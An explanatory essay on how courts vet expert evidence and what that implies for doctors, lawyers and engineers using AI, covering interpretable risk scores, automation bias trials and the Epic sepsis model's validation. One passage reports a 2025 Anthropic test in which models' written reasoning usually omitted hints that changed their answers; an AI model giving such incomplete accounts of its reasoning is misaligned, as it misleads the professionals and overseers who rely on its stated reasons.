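Durán and his colleagues admit that some indicators may be unavailable, for instance when a company keeps its training process secret, and that a few indicators can then have too much influence. They also have no objective way to weigh the indicators against each other. When technical information is missing, they suggest putting more emphasis on social indicators, such as peer review and certification. They expect judges and juries to rely mostly on these anyway, because they are easier to check than error rates.

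Bite-mark evidence shows the danger of trusting a method without a measured error rate. It had qualified practitioners, years of acceptance by courts and a theory that sounded plausible. It lacked only a good record on cases with known answers, the indicator that would have exposed the problem. Courts should therefore require an error rate measured under conditions like those of the case, however widely the method has been accepted.

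The program for spotting criminals does not really count against this, because its accuracy figure came from a bad test. A better test would have used photographs of criminals and non-criminals taken in the same way. Still, the lack of a supporting theory gave readers a reason to look for a flaw in the test.

A harder objection appears in an abstract published by Politecnico di Milano for a talk defending the theory. A system's errors may be serious even when they are too few to affect its overall record. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time, but all its mistakes involve people with a rare condition that affects 2% of patients. It is then wrong for half of the patients with that condition. A doctor could truthfully tell one of them that the system is 99% accurate, but that would be a bad reason to rely on it in his case.

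### The case for models people can read

In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that developers should build systems people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She and the law professor Brandon Garrett apply this argument to criminal justice in a 2024 article.

A model is called *interpretable* if a person can follow how it combined the facts to reach its result. An *explainable* model comes with an explanation produced afterwards, which may only approximate what the model did. Publishing a model's formula makes it *transparent*, but the formula may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

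Garrett and Rudin reject the assumption that people have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. For data that fit into a table, such as ages and numbers of arrests, they report that most modern methods are about equally accurate. Their best example concerns COMPAS, the secret program in the *Loomis* case, which supposedly uses up to 137 pieces of information. Researchers found that a much simpler rule predicted rearrest about as well. It predicts that a person will be rearrested within two years if any of these is true:

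- the person has more than three prior crimes;
- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior crimes.

Whether somebody commits another crime depends on so many chance events that no model predicts it very well. According to research that Garrett and Rudin cite, many models tend to predict such outcomes about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

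The simple rule also makes mistakes easier to find. If a clerk records four prior crimes for a 40-year-old man who has only three, the man can see that the error changed his result. Loomis could check the facts that went into his COMPAS score, but not how much each one affected it.

Garrett and Rudin concede that neural networks are currently the best technique for images, sound and large bodies of text. They point to a 2019 experiment in which an interpretable network classified objects such as birds as accurately as opaque ones did. The interpretable network could show, for example, that it had identified a red-bellied woodpecker partly by its bright red cap. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that an interpretable program would be as good as an opaque one at comparing faces in grainy images from a shop's camera.

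The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Durán and his colleagues mostly discuss faces and voices, where an interpretable system may be less accurate than an opaque one. Garrett and Rudin are most convincing about risk scores, where an interpretable system seems to be just as accurate. When it is, courts have no good reason to use an opaque one in sentencing. Garrett and Rudin (2023) would put a substantial burden on the government to justify any opaque AI in a criminal case. The redraft of Rule 707 is more lenient, since it lets strong validation make up for the lack of an explanation.

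### What does the affected person need to know?

Garrett also makes an argument that would apply even to an accurate system. In a Duke Law article (2026), he says that people are entitled to meaningful notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes away their life, liberty or property, and that "a black box system offers no notice". *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats the rationale for a decision as essential to challenging it. A defendant who is told only that a program is right 70% of the time can dispute only that figure, but if he learns that it counted four prior crimes, he can object that his cousin committed one of them.

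*Herring v. United States*, which Garrett and Rudin discuss, involved a similar mistake. Police arrested Herring on a warrant listed in the sheriff's database. A court had recalled the warrant months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. The database may have been right about nearly every other warrant, but that did not help Herring. The mistake could be found because the police had a specific reason for arresting him, the warrant, which a clerk could look up and see was no longer valid.

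Reasons about a person's own case are valuable because they let him correct mistakes that a general error rate will not reveal. They don't have to explain everything the system did. A person accused because of a face match cannot dispute the similarity score, but he can say that the camera's clock was wrong or that he was in another city. The government should at least give him the images, the conditions of the test and the other evidence against him.

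A reason can also be easy to understand without being a good one. The simple rule for predicting rearrest gives every 19-year-old man the same prediction, even if he has never committed another crime. He can follow the reasoning, but it takes very little about him into account. He would still want to know how often the rule is wrong about men like him.

### Explanations in the forensic record

Many discredited forensic examiners could give detailed reasons for their conclusions, including the fire investigators in the Willingham case and the FBI examiners who misidentified Brandon Mayfield. Those reasons probably made the conclusions more convincing, but they did not make them reliable.

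However, the signs of arson were at least definite enough to test. The claim that cracked glass proves somebody used fuel applies to all fires, so Lentini and his colleagues could refute it. If the investigators had said only that they knew from long experience that it was arson, the scientists would have had nothing so specific to disprove.

They could still have measured how often the investigators were wrong about fires with known causes. But an error rate of, say, 40% would not have shown which convictions were unsafe. Once scientists knew that cracked glass was an unreliable sign of arson, lawyers could search old cases for testimony that relied on it.

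An explanation can also reveal a flaw in an AI program that a test misses. Durán and his colleagues mention a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures were usually in snow. If the test pictures had the same pattern, the program would have passed. An explanation that highlighted the snow would have exposed the program's reliance on it, and the developers would have known which pictures to use in a better test.

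Explanations are therefore most useful to people who are trying to prove a system wrong and have the time and knowledge to do it. A professional who uses one to reassure herself is more like the jurors who found the fire investigators convincing. She needs evidence that a system has been tested and is reliable before she trusts it, however persuasive its explanation. An explanation can still give her a reason to doubt a system with a good record.

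### Do AI explanations help users notice mistakes?

A busy doctor may not have time to look for flaws in an explanation. In an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, hospital clinicians in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. Without AI they were right 73% of the time, according to a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research.

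The researchers then showed the clinicians predictions from an AI model. Half of them also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

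Some of the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 paper on the experiment, reports that 457 clinicians took part and that the biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps did not significantly reduce this loss. Roughly, clinicians who would have diagnosed 73 of 100 patients correctly on their own got 76 or 77 right with the good model and 62 with the biased ones.

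Experience helps professionals resist wrong AI advice, but not enough. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and made the first ten correct to win the radiologists' confidence. In the later cases, very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The radiologists' own judgment gave them little protection, though the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, which may be far more often than in a good commercial system.

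More recent reviews of explanations report mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it assessed, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions, and then to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people saw different types of explanation. The most successful type showed how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. It improved people's understanding, trust and satisfaction, although greater trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable. The participants were also not doctors.

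The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study of clinicians that used a better measure. The researchers gave clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect AI recommendations and counted how often the clinicians accepted the correct ones and rejected the incorrect ones. Explanations improved the overall score. But the review also found studies in which people relied too much on AI, particularly when its explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

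The difference may lie in what the explanation lets a user check. A heatmap shows which part of an image a model relied on, but not what it inferred from that part. A model could rely on the correct part of a lung and still misclassify fluid as an infection. If the heatmap highlights a label in the corner of the X-ray, a doctor has a clear reason to be suspicious, but she will notice it only if she asks what the label has to do with pneumonia.

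Telling users about a system's mistakes may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warning them that it could be wrong reduced how much of its bias they took on. Such a warning is only about the system's reliability and does not explain any particular answer. However, the diseases, images and AI were all fictitious, so it is unclear how much a warning would help a doctor who sees it every day.

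*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. The experiments partly support the claim about accuracy, at least when the AI is good. Using explanations to justify decisions is riskier, because a clinician could use the same explanation to justify following a bad system. Blackman reviewed the arguments for and against requiring explanations in medicine and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

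### When the AI writes out its reasons

Chatbots can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which look much more like a colleague's explanation than a heatmap does. But a chatbot generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes how it reached the answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) warns that such explanations, like heatmaps, can make a system seem more interpretable than it is. Doctors may also trust a wrong answer more if it comes with fluent, confident reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

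Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones by changing the question. For example, they can ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time that the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C but its written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2025 and found that the models they tested usually didn't mention such hints. Newer models may behave differently.

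People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them, as the FBI examiner did when he reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. An AI system's reasons can have value even if they are an incomplete account of how it reached its answer, but a professional cannot treat them as a record of what happened inside the system.

A doctor can still check whether the reasons an AI system gives are true. Suppose the system advises against a drug because the patient's potassium is too high. She can look up the blood test and the drug's safety information. If both support the advice, she has her own reason for the conclusion, and it no longer matters much how the system reached it. She also has to ask what the explanation leaves out, since the system could cite a correct blood test but not account for a more important one. If she cannot check the reasons herself, she can only rely on how often the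 system has been right about patients like hers.

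## How far does the comparison with courts hold for other professionals?

Judges should have asked how often experts were right about bite marks and hair. A doctor can likewise ask how often an AI system is right about patients like hers, and engineers and lawyers who use AI can ask the same about their own work. But their positions are not quite the same as a judge's, and the differences affect how badly they need the answer and how easily they can get it.

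### How their positions differ

| Feature | Judge screening an expert | Professional using AI | Who is better placed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and deciding | The judge screens, and usually a jury decides | The same person does both | The judge, because somebody else weighs the evidence afterwards |
| An opponent | The other side may attack the expert | A lawyer has one, a doctor has none, and an engineer may have a colleague who checks the design | The judge, if the other side can afford its own expert |
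| Questioning the source | Lawyers can ask the expert for reasons | The user can only query the system again | The judge in a single case, the professional if somebody runs many test cases |
| Feedback | The judge rarely learns whether the expert was right | There is often some, though it may be late or misleading | The professional |
| Knowledge of the field | Usually little | Usually a lot | The professional |
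| Changes to the source | Forensic methods change slowly | An update can change a system overnight | The judge |
| Repetition of an error | A careless expert affects a few trials, a bad method many | Every user of the system may get the same wrong answer | The judge, although one good test of a system can protect all its users |

A judge applies the same standard of proof to every expert, however much is at stake, but a doctor can set hers according to what she plans to do. A warning that is right one time in eight is enough reason to check on a patient, but not to operate. She can also order a blood test, while a judge mostly has to rule on the evidence the parties bring. But she has to set her standard and gather any further evidence before treatment starts, because no jury will weigh the evidence again after her.

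Untested methods survived for decades in criminal trials, where many defendants could not afford an expert of their own. Doctors never have an opponent to challenge the evidence. The company that sold the AI system has little reason to volunteer its weak points, and patients seldom know enough to object. A lawyer's opponent will probably look up the cases cited in his brief, but by then the judge has the brief too. An engineer may have a colleague who checks the design, which works if the colleague redoes the calculation from scratch. The examiners who verified the Mayfield fingerprint instead started from the conclusion they were checking. Doctors do have one advantage over judges, because parties choose expert witnesses who support their side, while nobody chose the hospital's AI system to support one side of a particular patient's case.

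Professionals also differ in the feedback they get. An engineer can load a sample beam until it bends, and a doctor may get a biopsy result within days. But treatment can hide whether a warning was right, as a prison sentence does with a prediction of reoffending. If a patient receives antibiotics after a warning of infection and recovers, he may have had a dangerous infection or none.

Forensic methods changed so slowly that courts could cite decades-old rulings on them, though this was often unwise. AI software changes faster, so a hospital may rely on a sound test of a version that the company has since replaced. But the hospital can also run the software on 10,000 old scans with known diagnoses, more than any expert witness would have time to read.

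### What professionals do with wrong advice

Professionals can be misled by automated advice even in their own field. A radiologist should have a great advantage over the judge in *Joiner*, who had no training in cancer research, because she can assess the scan herself. Yet when radiologists received wrong suggestions about mammograms, even the most experienced rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contradictory information.

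Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included this training. They diagnosed six written cases using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the original recommendations. The averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases where they were planted, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would do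 better to ignore a system that is wrong half the time.

Advice from people can cause the same problem as advice from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the readers significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without it. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This is a problem because professionals are most likely to want help with those answers.

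How much harm this does in practice depends on how often the system is wrong. Researchers who study wrong advice have to plant a lot of it. They did so in half the cases in the Pakistani trial and 30% in the later part of the mammography experiment. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI, the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 readings, and 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Accuracy improved more often than it fell. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure seemed to make it more severe. It did not make it more frequent, but there were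 too few cases to be sure of that.

These results are compatible because a system can mislead its users whenever it is wrong and still make them more accurate overall, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases on her own, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice (these figures are invented). She gains 15 percentage points when the system is right and loses 35 when it is wrong, so it helps her overall if it is wrong in fewer than 30% of cases. If it is wrong in 2.3%, she will be right about 89% of the time.

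Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI helped doctors more. In one, doctors did better on patient-care tasks with GPT-4, though they took longer. In the other, which Everett and colleagues published in 2026, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

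Hospitals and law firms often depend on the belief that a qualified person who looks over an AI system's answers will reliably catch the bad ones. The trials are evidence against that belief. They are weaker evidence that doctors should stop second-guessing the system, because somebody had already selected and written down the relevant facts in these cases. On a ward the doctor has to find the facts first, and she may be the only person who notices that the record describes the wrong patient.

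### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. More than half of American hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

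Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked these figures at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was only 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the alerts were right. The model had some use, since it picked out 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

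Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. It had therefore measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it, whereas doctors need to be alerted to cases they have not recognised. Singh did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

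A later study showed how much this mattered. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score. If the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis a few hours later, the model appeared to have predicted it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 hospital stays and scored the same model in three ways:

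| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those made before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so alerts that are right 5% of the time are about as accurate as picking patients at random. Some of the fall is natural, because any model has less data early in a stay, but a hospital that bought this one for early warning was getting very little early warning from it.

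#### What a court's questions would have found

Suppose a hospital had questioned the model in 2018 the way a judge is supposed to question an expert's method.

| Question | Answer at the time | Would it have exposed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone outside the company tested it? | Not adequately | Partly, by showing that nobody independent knew how well it worked |
| What is its error rate? | Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | No, unless the hospital also asked how many alerts would be right and how Epic had counted |
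| Are there standards for using it? | Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8 | No |
| Do others in the field accept it? | Hundreds of hospitals came to use it | No, and the answer would have been reassuring |
| Does the test fit the purpose? | Epic's test counted sepsis from the moment clinicians acted | Yes |

The last question comes from *Daubert*'s requirement that evidence be relevant to the point in dispute, which lawyers call fit. The experts in *Joiner* failed on this question because their mouse studies, though real, did not show much about an electrician. A hospital could have asked in plain words at what point in a patient's stay a prediction counts as correct. Answering requires knowing that doctors often start treating sepsis before the diagnosis is certain, which a doctor is much more likely than a judge to know. It does not require advanced statistics.

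Seeing the list of inputs would have helped too. The first model was a form of logistic regression, a fairly simple method that adds up weighted factors, and anyone who saw antibiotics among the factors could have become suspicious. This supports Rudin's case for models people can read. But validation on the right question also exposed the flaw, and it measured how large the flaw was.

An alarm that tells doctors nothing new can still make them act sooner, and courts have no good equivalent for this. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki reports a study from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, in which Epic's early warning system led to faster antibiotic treatment and better outcomes. This does not contradict the Michigan results, because the Michigan study measured prediction and the MetroHealth study measured what happened when staff received alerts. A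 hospital should care more about what happens after alerts, but a good result in one emergency department may depend on how its staff respond to them.

#### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. The company changed its definition of sepsis to an international consensus standard, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports, and let hospitals adjust the model to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, higher than the old model's at every site. But when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

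Fit is still a difficulty because the consensus definition counts a case only if doctors order both cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated is therefore not counted. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. Sepsis rates at the four sites did not change after the new model was introduced, which is some reassurance.

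### What evidence do lawyers have?

Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers who use AI are less protected from its errors than they seem. They seem better protected than doctors because they can look up every case an AI system cites, and their opponents will do the same. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, studied the guidance for New York lawyers on using AI. Under that guidance, a lawyer is expected to understand a tool's limits, check its output in proportion to the task, and review a document before filing it. To do this sensibly, Williams says, a lawyer has to know how often the tool fails at that task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reader is to catch them.

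Nobody has assembled that evidence for generative AI in law, though studies have measured how often particular products fail. In one, general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly. In another, commercial research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Both studies tested products that are now old, and neither graded how serious the errors were or how easily a lawyer would spot them.

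Courts and bar associations have responded with training, checklists and mandatory review. Williams thinks they have mistaken having these procedures for evidence that the procedures work. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to independently verify AI output, but one of its lawyers filed invented material. The court sent the lawyer on a course. Relying on policies and training in this way resembles relying on an expert who is well qualified and follows the laboratory's manual, when nobody has measured whether the method works.

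Review also catches false statements much better than omissions. A lawyer can detect a made-up case by searching for it, but if the AI leaves out a binding decision, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch omissions even in principle, because the lawyer would have to redo the research. That goes a little too far, because a specialist who knows the leading cases will notice if one is absent, just as a doctor may notice that a list of diagnoses omits the obvious one. But a lawyer working outside their speciality, or someone without a lawyer, will not notice, and these are the people with most reason to use the tool.

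Software does not yet solve this problem. Williams describes a 2026 test of programs that look for faulty citations in legal briefs. The program that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The programs were good at detecting citations to cases that do not exist, but poor at detecting when a brief misdescribes a real case.

#### The exception

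Lawyers do have good evidence about one kind of AI. In large lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the dispute, and for more than a decade American courts have let lawyers use software to sort them. Lawyers read a random sample and compare their decisions with the software's. From this they can estimate its recall (the share of relevant documents it found) and its precision (the share of its selections that are relevant). If it found 80 of the 100 relevant documents in the sample, its recall is about 80%.

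Williams gives three reasons why this works. The set of documents is fixed, a person can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the court accepts an error rate because nobody expects a perfect search. A legal brief differs in all three ways. Each brief is unique, checking it thoroughly may take as long as writing it, and one invented case can cause a scandal even if the other 40 citations are sound.

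The uniqueness of each brief seems the weakest of these obstacles. Every patient is unique too, but researchers still count how often doctors diagnose patients correctly. Researchers could give an AI system 200 legal research questions whose answers specialists have already agreed on, and count the binding cases it missed. Williams himself wants shared tests of roughly this kind, kept up to date and reported separately for each task. Getting specialists to agree on the answers is the expensive part.

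### Who should do the testing?

New York's documents leave much of this work to whoever is using the tool. They advise legal aid organisations to track their own error rates, and in *Weber* a judge had to improvise an experiment with Copilot. Williams calls this a misallocation, and the sepsis model shows why he is right. At the rate of sepsis in the Michigan study, a doctor who treats 300 hospital patients a year will see about 20 with the disease. With so few cases, she could not reliably tell a model that catches 60% of them from one that catches 40%. She would also remember the false alarms but have no list of the patients the model had missed.

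A hospital group can do much better. Before deciding whether to use Epic's second model, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts ran it for more than five months without showing clinicians the scores, so its alerts could not prompt orders that would then make its predictions look correct. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 across 198,494 hospital visits, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They also repeated Kamran's check. Under the consensus definition, the AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

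Many hospitals have too few cases to test a model reliably on their own. The group's two smallest hospitals together recorded between 19 and 102 sepsis cases during the test, depending on the definition. If a model caught 15 of 19 cases, its true success rate could be from about 54% to 94%. Small hospitals need somebody to pool their results or test the model for them.

Central testing has its own dangers. If the institution makes a mistake, all its users repeat it, much as courts in several states admitted TrueAllele by relying on one weak ruling. The institution may test for the wrong thing. New York's court system approves AI tools for its staff, but Williams notes that approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. Institutions can also be slow to react. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still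 using the first sepsis model, four years after the Michigan study.

One good test also doesn't show that a model will work well at every hospital. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied its threshold from another could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of nine hospitals, which found that the first model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The best arrangement is probably one large independent test for all hospitals, followed by a smaller check at each hospital and another after each update.

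This corresponds to PCAST's distinction between the two kinds of validity. Individual doctors have no more reason to investigate whether a model can predict sepsis at all than individual Maryland judges had to rule on firearms identification. But only someone who knows the patient can judge whether the model's answer is reliable for that patient, and the hospital has to give the doctor the information she needs to do so. For example, Epic's second model cannot make accurate predictions during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and before any blood count, so a doctor who did not know about this limit might be reassured by the absence of an alert.
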